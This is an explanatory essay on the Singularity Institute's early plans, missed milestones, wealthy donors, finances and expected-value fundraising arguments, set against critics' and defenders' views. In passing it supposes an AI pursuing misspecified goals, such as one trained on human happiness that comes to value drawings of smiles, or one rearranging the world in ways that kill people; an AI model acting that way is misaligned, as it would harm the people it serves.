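# Singularity organisations, their wealthy donors, and the charge that they sell promises

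## What the dispute is about

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Since 2000, a handful of charities and institutes have formed around this prediction. Some set out to build such a machine, some to keep it from doing harm, and others to teach the public about the singularity. They raised money from a few very rich people, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payment company PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of the calling service Skype. Critics say these groups took donors' money for promises about the future without showing a method that anyone could check. Defenders reply that research on distant problems always looks like this at first, and that some of the funded work succeeded. Some of the same groups were early to warn that AI could be dangerous, so the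 dispute over their fundraising is also about whether to believe those warnings.

### Versions of the singularity

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. A fellow writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if the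 singularity never came, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and no machine would ever "wake up".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the idea of the singularity, thinks technology improves along exponential curves, so a forecaster can calculate when it will cross a given threshold. He puts the singularity at about 2045. The science writer Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes Kurzweil as expecting "20,000 years of progress" in the 21st century. Kurzweil has also written that people alive after the singularity will live as long as they want.

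The version that matters most for the charities came from the statistician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better machine, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, took up this version. Yudkowsky (2007) compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the series dies out after about ten improvements in all. If it is 1.1, the total passes a thousand within fifty rounds and keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. Researchers still argue about where the feedback would come from. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*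 separates loops in software, chip technology and chip production, and considers whether software alone could be enough.

Yudkowsky complained that people kept mixing these ideas together. They conflict in their strong forms, although the modest forms support one another. Anyone who extends today's curves to the year 2099 is assuming both that superhuman minds are predictable, which Vinge denied, and that such minds would not speed up progress, contrary to Good's argument. A missed date on one of Kurzweil's curves is therefore evidence against Kurzweil's method but has little bearing on Good's feedback loop. The curves also give donors no argument for the loop.

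How likely is any of it? The physicist Michael Nielsen tried in 2011 to work out what a reasonable person could believe, by splitting the singularity into steps. Let A be human-level AI within 100 years, B the rapid self-improvement of that AI, and C a world changed beyond recognition. Since each step requires the one before it,

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Nielsen allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and 0.2 to 0.9 for the last. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 percent, and the high ends give just over 70 percent. Nielsen thought anyone whose estimate fell outside that range was claiming to understand brains and computers better than anybody did. The range justifies neither ridicule nor certainty, and a donor can't use it to judge whether a gift would change anything.

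### Builders, warners and promoters

Critics often treat the organisations as a single movement, but they offered donors quite different things.

Some Singularity organisations promise to create the new technology or make it arrive sooner. The Singularity Institute began as one of these. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) quotes at length from the Institute's 2002 fundraising material, which presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct remedy for cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty, and included the question "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?"

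Warners want to reduce the danger from a technology they expect somebody to build. By 2010 the same institute looked like a warner. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by a charity evaluator whose readers kept asking about the institute, described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities. But the institute still wanted a theory of "Friendly AI", its name for a superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want, and it hoped either to build that AI itself or to give the theory to whoever did.

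Promoters of the singularity run courses and conferences, with Singularity University the obvious example. Gelles (2009), in *A crash course in emerging technologies*, found its founders in a one-room office on NASA's Silicon Valley campus and called the venture "pseudo-academic".

Gleiberman thinks the differences are mostly presentation. On this account, transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, learned in the early 2000s that open enthusiasm put people off, so they began to talk about safety while still advocating the same technologies. For example, a 2002 strategy document by the transhumanist James Hughes advised colleagues that they would win more public support by concentrating on safety and fairness. Other critics group an even wider set of movements under the label TESCREAL.

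Gleiberman shows that the groups overlapped in people and aims, but treating them as one makes it impossible to test any of them. An organisation that sets out to build a machine has failed if it produces none, one that warns about the machine may be content with that result, and a school should answer for what its students learned. The overlap still matters because an organisation that moves from building to warning can drop its old promise without ever accounting for it.

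Donors did not necessarily share the views of the groups they supported. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of GiveWell, noted in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Neither view fits well with the institute's belief that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky guessed that the two might be backing its annual conference, or ambitious technology in general, rather than its work on Friendly AI.

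### The critics' case

The criticism comes down to three claims, each of which somebody can check.

**The groups promise results that they cannot date or specify.** The programmer Greg Fish wrote in World of Weird Things' *the technological singularity, revisited again* (2010) that the idea was too vague to say what would count as a singularity, and that only later historians could say whether one had happened. This goes too far as a charge against all advocates, since Vinge gave a range of years and Kurzweil has given many dates. In 2009, for instance, Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. Becker points out that it could not, but the prediction was specific. The charge fits organisations better than authors. Karnofsky read the Singularity Institute's strategic plan and monthly updates and still found "no clear metrics or goals" by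 which it was committing to be judged, apart from basic tasks such as a new website and loose ones such as publishing more papers.

**They have no method that outsiders can test.** A verifiable method is a stated way of working whose progress others can check before the final goal is reached. When a commenter asked Fish to suppose that someone had built a machine able to conquer humanity, Fish refused and asked what technology it would use, how it was built, and what its original goal was. In World of Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), he described this style of argument as a black box with whatever technology the author needs "magically in it". It is fair to demand such details from someone trying to build the machine, but less fair to demand them from someone warning about it, who can have good reason to worry without knowing how to make one. Karnofsky's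 criticism applies to both. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, meaning regular real-world tests of whether an organisation's work is succeeding, and that the institute had passed up chances to create them.

Critics say that rich donors' enthusiasm takes the place of expert judgement. HuffPost UK's *A Singular Sort of Cult* described the institute's backers as a "high-powered cabal" and mentioned that Thiel had put up $100,000 to match other people's gifts. Having a wealthy backer doesn't show that an idea is bad. Karnofsky made the narrower and more damaging complaint that, given the size of the institute's claims, good arguments ought to have won it more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views. Checking the critics' claim requires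 finding out which specialists looked at the work, what they concluded, and whether anybody asked them before the money arrived.

### The defenders' case

Karnofsky also wrote one of the fullest statements of the other side. In 2016, by then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he set out the case for "hits-based giving", funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. A million-dollar grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder who cares about results should be willing to make either.

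Applied to the singularity groups, the defence also makes three claims.

**Early research has no short-term measures.** Karnofsky wrote that work meant to influence science or policy is inherently hard to test in ways that predict success, and that most of philanthropy's past major successes had no strong evidence beforehand. A funder who insisted on such evidence would mostly fund ideas that others had already explored.

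Few others will pay for this work, because governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders, while a philanthropist can back an unusual idea for decades. One of Karnofsky's examples is Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Other funders may have overlooked a neglected idea, but they may also have rejected it for good reasons. Karnofsky acknowledged that a funder who seeks out neglected projects risks choosing ones that others rejected for good reasons.

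**The benefits often arrive where nobody planned them.** Defenders need this claim when a group misses its stated goal but something useful happens in a related area. Open Philanthropy made a milder claim, that hits are rare and probably hard to predict. The claim about unplanned benefits is the easiest of the three to abuse, since a sympathetic historian can credit almost any later success to an earlier gift. To support it, someone has to trace the path from the money to the benefit, ask what would have happened without the gift, and count the failures too. Karnofsky conceded that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, the tendency to remember successes and forget failures. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, lists some disappointments of its own in *Hits-Based Giving*, including malaria research that has advanced the science without yet saving lives,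 and a campaign for pandemic spending, most of which legislators never authorised.

### Promising as a normal part of science

Sociologists have studied this kind of promising for decades, mostly in fields unrelated to the singularity. The central observation of this work, called the sociology of expectations, is that promises turn into requirements, as Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology*. A researcher attracts money, staff and allies by saying what a new technology could do. The funders then want something more definite, such as a prototype or a milestone, and the researcher is obliged to deliver it. Success makes the next promise easier to make. A researcher who fails still has salaries to pay and supporters to keep, and so usually promises again, with a later date or a revised goal.

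Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that when a technology disappoints, its promoters tend to blame a lack of resources, saying there was too little money or too much legislation, or that society was not ready. This explanation makes the failure a reason to give more and leaves the promoters' credibility unexamined.

The same happens outside fringe groups. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, through two decades or more of documents, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policy-makers, and focus groups with members of the public. The field had promised a convenient supply of organs, but animals differ enough from people for the body to reject their tissue, and are similar enough for diseases to cross over. Brown and Michael describe hopes across the life sciences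 swinging between revolution and despair, and note that failed expectations have in some cases badly damaged the reputation of whole professions and institutions. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, reports much the same of fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology, where early hopes often far exceed the eventual results.

Like a respectable transplant laboratory, the Singularity Institute made large promises and then needed money to keep making them. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, treats promises as part of research and asks why gloomy stories about AI have done so well in the media. Pessimistic groups can fall into the same cycle, because a warning can attract attention and funds just as a promise can, and a group with staff to pay has some reason to keep warning. Commercial AI now depends on the same cycle at a vastly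 larger scale. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, writes that the trillions going into the industry both require hype and add to it.

### What would count as evidence

If everybody makes promises, the useful evidence is what happens afterwards. The critics' case would be stronger if a group's plans contained no goals specific enough to miss, or if the group missed its dates and set new ones without explaining why. It would also be stronger if competent outsiders reviewed the work itself, not just the fundraising material, and found little progress. As for the donors, it would be telling if they gave money despite specialists' doubts, or if nobody consulted specialists.

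The defenders' case would be stronger if the group produced intermediate results that outsiders could check and use. It would also be stronger if independent specialists and funders later took up a problem that only a few rich donors had been willing to support, particularly if they built on the earlier work. In 2012, Karnofsky said his opinion of the institute would improve with clear public endorsements of its arguments from Thiel and Kurzweil, and with harmless inventions that anyone could recognise as an achievement, preferably ones that would sell.

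The two sides are closer on standards than their rhetoric suggests. Coefficient Giving asks for clear goals and legible outputs, and declines to fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, though it does not require expert consensus or strong prior evidence. A group that fails this test cannot use hits-based giving as a defence. The two sides still disagree about whether to fund work before it has results, and how long to wait for them.

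Brown and Michael found that people commonly redefine their past expectations to fit what happened, so plans, accounts and forecasts written at the time deserve more weight than later recollections, whether friendly or hostile. It also helps to judge a group's forecast separately from its work. If superhuman AI arrives inside Vinge's window, the people who predicted it will have been right about something important, but the research their donors paid for may still have made no difference to the outcome.

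## From a plan to build an AI to a charity with a few rich donors, 2000–2010

About seven months before the Singularity Institute was founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, published a plan for it on his website, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He proposed to set off Good's intelligence explosion with a "seed AI", a program that would start less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. He set 2010 as the target date and said 2005 would be better. In an October 1999 mailing-list post, *The next 100 months*, he had hoped that the institute would be testing an AI by July 2007 (Yudkowsky, 1999).

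Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date because he expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom, to arrive around then and quickly lead to wars that could kill everyone. He guessed that AI would otherwise arrive around 2020, so he thought somebody had to bring it forward by ten years. He described 2010 as a deadline rather than the most likely date of success. The date is therefore a fair test of the project he wanted people to fund, though not a good test of his forecasting.

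The work would begin with Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, a set of AI tools for writing and debugging ordinary software. Companies would adopt Aicore because it cut their costs, and volunteers would improve it because anyone could read and change the code. Yudkowsky hoped that a whole industry would grow up around these tools and do much of the groundwork for a seed AI. The institute would finish the seed AI and run it on a rented supercomputer. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year, have Aicore doing something impressive in two or three years, and have a substantial number of users after four. He labelled all his development times "wild guesses". He did not schedule the remaining six years because he expected to revise any such plan almost completely.

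An outsider could have checked these early stages, so the plan was more specific than critics of singularity groups would suggest. Its weakness was that Flare existed only as half a megabyte of private notes. Yudkowsky admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning software advertised before it exists. By May 2001 a mailing-list reader, Adrian Tymes, had written that without a specification it was hard to see how Flare would solve the problems that the plan assumed it had solved. Atkins (2001), the institute's director, replied in *Making HAL Your Pal* that readers could rely on only the documents on the institute's own website to be up to date.

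### What happened to the promises

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute stated its purpose in its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It began accepting donations in April 2001, after gaining tax-exempt status.

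The early donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists, according to a Wikipedia article that a blogger reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article seems to be written by a supporter but is useful for dates. Yudkowsky lived partly on research grants from the institute between 2002 and 2005. In *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor who read the institute's tax filings reports a note in them that no public funds went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. This suggests that someone close to the institute, quite possibly Atkins, paid for his work.

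By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now believed he understood seed AI better and that a private team could design one in three stages, with fewer resources and without volunteers or a new industry. He set aside Aicore, the product that ordinary businesses would have tested for him, and kept the old plan as a fallback. The first revision therefore made the promise bolder before the institute had released any software.

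The revised plan kept Flare, a programming language, and the institute formally launched the project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare programs and their data would share one format, XML, which makes it easy to attach extra information to any part of a document. In *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that "current programming tools for AI are inadequate" and that Flare would let an AI examine and alter its own code. In the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), a page headed "Earth needs Flare", the developers predicted that merely learning to read the language would change how people thought about programming. Yet eighteen months after the original plan, the Singularity Institute (2001) still called Flare "a proposal" in its project overview. The institute shelved it within a year. According to the Wikipedia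 article, staff had decided that inventing a language for the problem only showed how little of the theory they understood.

The seed AI had its own milestones. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted first to get the parts working in isolation, and then to have them jointly produce one "choreographed" thought, with every step arranged in advance by the designers. Outsiders could have checked either result, but Yudkowsky's later account implies that he had no working code when he stopped the following year.

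The institute did produce documents. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would differ from a human's. It emphasised that an AI would have no complex built-in tendencies, such as arrogance or empathy, unless its programmers put them there. A shorter set of guidelines appeared at the same time. Specialists could check these documents for mistakes, though neither was a working program.

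| Promise | Hoped-for date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flare, a language suited to AI | First release within a year of starting | The institute launched the project in 2001, shelved it in 2002 and formally cancelled it in 2003 |
| Aicore, AI tools for business software | Impressive results in two to three years, many users in four | Yudkowsky set it aside in 2000 in favour of a private seed AI project |
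| A seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Yudkowsky stopped in late 2002, and the institute never produced one |
| A design for Friendly AI | None | Yudkowsky published one in 2001 and revised the theory in 2004 |
| A donor rich enough to end money worries | None | Peter Thiel began giving in the winter of 2005–06, on a much smaller scale |

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a September 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that a working version would have been fatal. Until then he had assumed that if humanity survived, the singularity would come and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he took up Friendly AI, failure had not seemed a real possibility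 to him. Now he believed that someone could follow the rules of science, run the best project available and still kill everybody. He thought the only safe policy would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

He also described how saying so lowered a person's standing with audiences and other AI researchers. They gave credit to people who had a program, or who at least promised to write one as soon as somebody funded them. Someone who wanted to build a general AI, but said he did not know how and was trying to find out, had no recognised place in the field.

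Events at the time fit the essay fairly well, although Yudkowsky wrote it six years later and had an obvious interest in presenting a retreat as wise. The institute had just dropped Flare for lack of theory. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. He blamed his own reasoning rather than a lack of resources, the excuse Pesch found among promoters of disappointing technologies.

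In the comments under the essay, one reader thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and would probably finish after a rival had built the first powerful AI. Another complained that Yudkowsky's position had never been tested or produced anything others could evaluate. If the danger was as great as he thought, he was right to stop, but he also gave up the program that donors might one day have inspected.

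The institute changed course more slowly than he did. In 2004 it published a job description for seed AI programmers, and in 2005 it still tentatively planned to write the program in an ordinary language such as C++ or Java. It kept its original stated purpose through 2006. From 2007 it aimed to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and to build a research community. It kept these aims until 2010, when it switched to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

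In 2008 the institute even gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source AI software project led by the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel. Google's summer programme for student programmers funded eleven interns. The institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore a better account of his own work than of what donors were paying for.

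Yudkowsky spent most of the following years writing essays about reasoning, and finished a long series of them in April 2009. He started LessWrong in February 2009, a discussion site that the institute described as a key place for recruitment. Many participants in the institute's new Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of it there. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter story about rational thinking, and several of the institute's larger donors later came to it through the story. Recognition from specialists was rarer. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time. The mention showed that two prominent researchers thought the idea worth students' attention, but it didn't show that the theory worked.

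### Bill Hibbard reads the theory

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, examined the Singularity Institute's recommendations for how an AI should learn its highest goals. The recommendations depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and he found no rigorous standard for these terms even in the longer documents. He argued that whoever built the AI could therefore define them in their own interest.

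Hibbard found a related gap in the definition of friendliness. The AI was supposed to draw its values from what all humans share rather than from individual personalities, but only a machine that was already superintelligent could separate the two. Hibbard wanted to know which values would guide the AI before it became superintelligent, and found that the institute had left the choice to the programmers.

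Hibbard's main complaint was about politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations passed by Congress would be "completely unworkable", and had argued that the most advanced projects would employ the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard answered that researchers would not make the decisions. He said corporations would build AI for profit and governments would build it for power, and the most dangerous systems would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations". He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, and a government agency to monitor AI development. The institute asked him to draft an enforceable rule, and he did.

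In 2004 Yudkowsky revised the theory and called it Collective Volition. Instead of programmers having to write down the right values, a very powerful, non-conscious process would predict what humanity as a whole would want, and act on the answer if the predictions converged. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that this removed the undefined terms. But he doubted that the predictions would ever converge, and pointed out that if they did not, nothing in the theory would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. Because Yudkowsky also advised against political fights over the design of AI, Hibbard inferred that the institute could succeed only by building AI before anyone else. He found that hard to imagine, given competitors such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense.

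Some of Hibbard's arguments were weak. He relied on the physicist Roger Penrose's claim, which few specialists accept, that a machine based on a consistent mathematical system must be less capable than a person. He also wanted to train AI on expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might cover the universe with little smiley faces, and Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine could tell a person from a drawing. But a machine that can tell them apart can still have been trained to value the drawing. Hibbard's political argument has held up better, since large companies with enormous computers now build the leading systems.

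Both critiques were public. Donors who wanted a technical opinion of the institute's work could have read the first for free from May 2003. The second is dated December 2005, the month Thiel offered the institute $100,000.

### Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky had planned the fundraising in as much detail as the software, and the fundraising went better. He thought $100,000 would be enough to start the institute, with $300,000 available to keep two programmers working for three years. About $10 million would pay for full development teams, and with $100 million to $1 billion, he thought, the institute would "definitely" reach the singularity. His main strategy was to find at least one donor so wealthy that the staff would never have to worry about money.

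He preferred individual donors because venture capitalists would insist on a proprietary product and foundations usually tied their grants to particular projects, whereas a rich person could pay for whatever the institute thought most important. He didn't expect much from small donors, because charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large ones. He also noted that individuals, unlike foundations, do not publish their criteria for giving. Relying on rich individuals left the institute free to change direction, but it also meant the institute avoided the review that a foundation might have required.

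The early sums were small. A three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. Thiel promised to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations made between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and they gave enough to claim the full amount. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the campaign ended.

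In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Together, these gifts came to $323,000, most of the institute's donations for the year. In *SIAI*, the prospective donor who read the filings had expected many small supporters and admitted to having been completely wrong.

Thiel and Kurzweil also helped the institute found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that first met at Stanford University in May 2006. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. By 2010 the event was making a surplus and had attracted coverage from *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science*. The prospective donor called it a particular success, reasoning that if the conference paid for itself, any good it did was effectively free.

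The Summit gave the institute results it could count, such as tickets and articles, but these measured public interest in the singularity rather than progress on the theory of Friendly AI. Joshua Fox, a sympathetic observer, thought the event had always been "off-topic" for the institute and praised its decision to sell the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012.

### The accounts

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted the institute to publish all its accounts, including salaries, because donors find it easier to trust an organisation whose finances they can see. In 2011 the prospective donor still had to piece the finances together from tax forms. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database entry compiled from the filings, has fuller figures for 2010.

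| Year | Income | Spending and pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $35,000 from the three-month appeal | Yudkowsky received a research grant in place of a salary |
| 2006 | Thiel's $100,000 match, which began in December 2005 | Officers' pay rose sharply |
| 2007 | $323,000 from three donors | The Summit cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | First registration fees from the Summit | The institute spent more than it received, and Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20 percent |
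| 2009 | A surplus over ordinary spending | Yudkowsky's pay was about $88,000 for twelve months, and the institute lost $118,803 to theft |
| 2010 | $914,898, including $756,002 in contributions and $158,891 from the Summit | $644,669, including $201,200 in executive pay |

The figures give little support to the idea that the founders were getting rich. Total pay for officers fell between 2006 and 2009 while donations grew. The 2009 filing shows $95,000 for Yudkowsky, but he said the payroll company had included an extra month by mistake, which implies the lower figure in the table. The prospective donor thought this reasonable for someone who could have worked as a software developer, and decided to give. The donor was an admitted sympathiser, though, and was judging financial management. The donor also asked how the value of the institute's core research could be verified in the years ahead.

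The institute was also still very small. Its income in 2010, the target year for the singularity, was in the range Yudkowsky had assigned to the stage of running one or two projects. A defender could fairly say that the original plan never got the money it called for. Yudkowsky's own account weakens this defence. He stopped because he thought the approach was dangerous, and more money would only have brought the danger sooner.

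### Matching gifts and dependence on a few people

In December 2010, Thiel invited donors to an evening of presentations by futurist groups. That month, Jaan Tallinn of Skype also became a sponsor of the institute. He and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts made between 21 December and 20 January, up to $125,000.

In a campaign like this, the sponsor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give, up to a limit. If the others give D and the limit is M, the charity receives

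D + min(D, M).

In Thiel's campaign, the other donors gave at least $100,000, so the institute received at least $200,000. Until donations reach the matching limit, each new dollar appears to bring in two. The actual gain depends on what the sponsor would have done without that dollar. If the sponsor would have given the matching dollar anyway with probability q, the new dollar adds 2 − q dollars on average. That is two dollars if the sponsor is strict about the condition and one if the sponsor always meant to pay in full. The new dollar also adds only one dollar if other people would have reached the limit without it.

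Matching still gives the charity a deadline and a reason to write to its supporters, and it may bring in new donors who will give again. The sponsor learns whether anyone else is willing to give. But money raised with a match is weaker evidence of independent support than the same amount raised without one, because some people give to claim the sponsor's money, and others because a famous investor's name reassures them.

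A small charity that relies on a few rich donors can lose much of its income when one of them changes his mind. The institute had little protection against this. Judging by its 2010 figures, it began the year with net assets of about $170,000, enough for roughly three months of spending at that year's rate. It ended the year with $439,831, enough for about eight months. The prospective donor advised it to save more and broaden its base of supporters.

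Dependence on a few donors can also affect what a charity works on. If those donors are satisfied, they can keep it going even when specialists are unimpressed, so its staff have good reason to avoid upsetting the donors. The accounts contain no sign that Thiel directed the research, and his money came after Yudkowsky had already turned to theory. But Yudkowsky had seen the risk in 2000, when he described a "nightmare scenario" in which the institute had a seed AI almost ready to run and the board consisted of "a group of funders that thought the Singularity sounded cool", who then lost their nerve or began to meddle with the design. By 2011, three of the institute's five board members were recent major donors, according to a comment under the prospective donor's analysis.

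## The argument that a small chance of success justifies a gift, 2009–2012

From 2009, the Singularity Institute and its supporters used a calculation that made each dollar it received look thousands of times more useful than a dollar given to an ordinary charity. The calculation relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one of the outcomes is the survival of humanity, even a small chance of achieving it gives an enormous expected number of lives saved.

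The institute used this idea in its fundraising. Anissimov (2010), in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected benefit to humanity per dollar. On LessWrong, one donor replied with $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, but also had stocks and bonds. Another sent a cheque for $13,200, and a student gave $100. Readers then argued over whether someone without other savings should do the same. One scored the institute's gain from $2,700 at 27 points and the hardship of losing a job with no savings at minus 300. Assuming a 3 percent risk of losing the job, this reader concluded that giving was clearly better. Another replied that one could choose numbers to favour either option.

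In 2011 Yudkowsky said that AI research could not compete for donations with a charity for sick kittens unless people understood ideas such as marginal expected utility, the extra good that one more unit of effort can be expected to do. Thiel expressed much the same idea in an investor's terms. The institute's appeal that summer quoted him as calling it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

### Bostrom's figure

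The largest number in the calculation came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom studied existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, quoted him at length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) to explain why donors should care.

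Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life. The quoted passage calls this 10^18 lives, but at a century each the total is 10^16, the figure that Bostrom goes on to use. Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. The expected benefit is

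10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

A reduction in risk far too small for anyone to detect could save a hundred million lives. If it cost $1 million, each dollar would save a hundred people.

Most of this value comes from the lives of people who do not exist yet. If a donor counts only the roughly seven billion people alive at the time, the same reduction is worth 70 lives, at about $14,000 each. Muehlhauser was open about this assumption and addressed his appeal to people who cared about future generations as well as their own.

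The sum also makes extinction more than a million times worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but lets humanity recover. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) records a disagreement about this. Karnofsky preferred to work on global catastrophes in general and doubted that a sharp line separated them from existential risks.

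### Eight lives for a dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave the opening and closing talks at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. In the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that a powerful AI would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that "most ways of rearranging humans would kill us". In the closing talk she put numbers on these premises and made a calculation that did not count future people. A LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists her numbers.

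| Step | Salamon's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People eventually build AI, if nothing else kills them first | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| Humanity manages to create safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 7.7% |

Salamon called the result 7 percent. Multiplying that by seven billion people gives 490 million lives. She then told the audience that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", and that half a day of work would save as many. That is eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life. In the following years, estimates of the cost of saving a life through a leading malaria charity were about $1,600.

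The figure of eight lives per dollar implies that Salamon divided the 490 million lives by roughly $60 million. The institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, so the divisor presumably represented a much larger effort over many years. At that rate, one year of the institute's spending would save 4.3 million lives in expectation, equivalent to about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing extinction, which some supporters found perfectly believable.

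Eyewitnesses disagreed about the talk. A New Atlantis blogger (2009) found the estimates "especially silly", but guessed that 7 percent was the chance of the world ending. On Salamon's figures, the danger without safeguards was 64 percent. The Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* called the talk "a very nice presentation" about how long to spend deciding what to think about. Its author disclosed having worked on that problem.

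Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said that the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower arrival of AI would make it only about ten times worse. She was right in the sense that even if each of her four probabilities was three times too high, making their product 81 times too high, a life would still cost only about $10.

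The estimate is much less reliable about the effect of donations. Dividing the total benefit by the total cost gives an average, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will change. The 30 percent for current work also holds only if the work is of the right kind. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* tests this assumption by considering two possible worlds. In one, intelligence has a clean mathematical theory of the sort the institute was looking for. In the other, which the paper's author thought three times as likely, AI is messy and depends on experiment. In that world, an institute that discouraged research on messy AI might leave people less able to make it safe, so a gift could do slight harm. Multiplying the effect by seven billion does not justify a gift if the donor does not know whether the effect is positive.

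Muehlhauser later said that the estimate was nowhere near as robust as Salamon had claimed. In 2013 Salamon agreed. She said that her estimate of what a donation would achieve had fallen but was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

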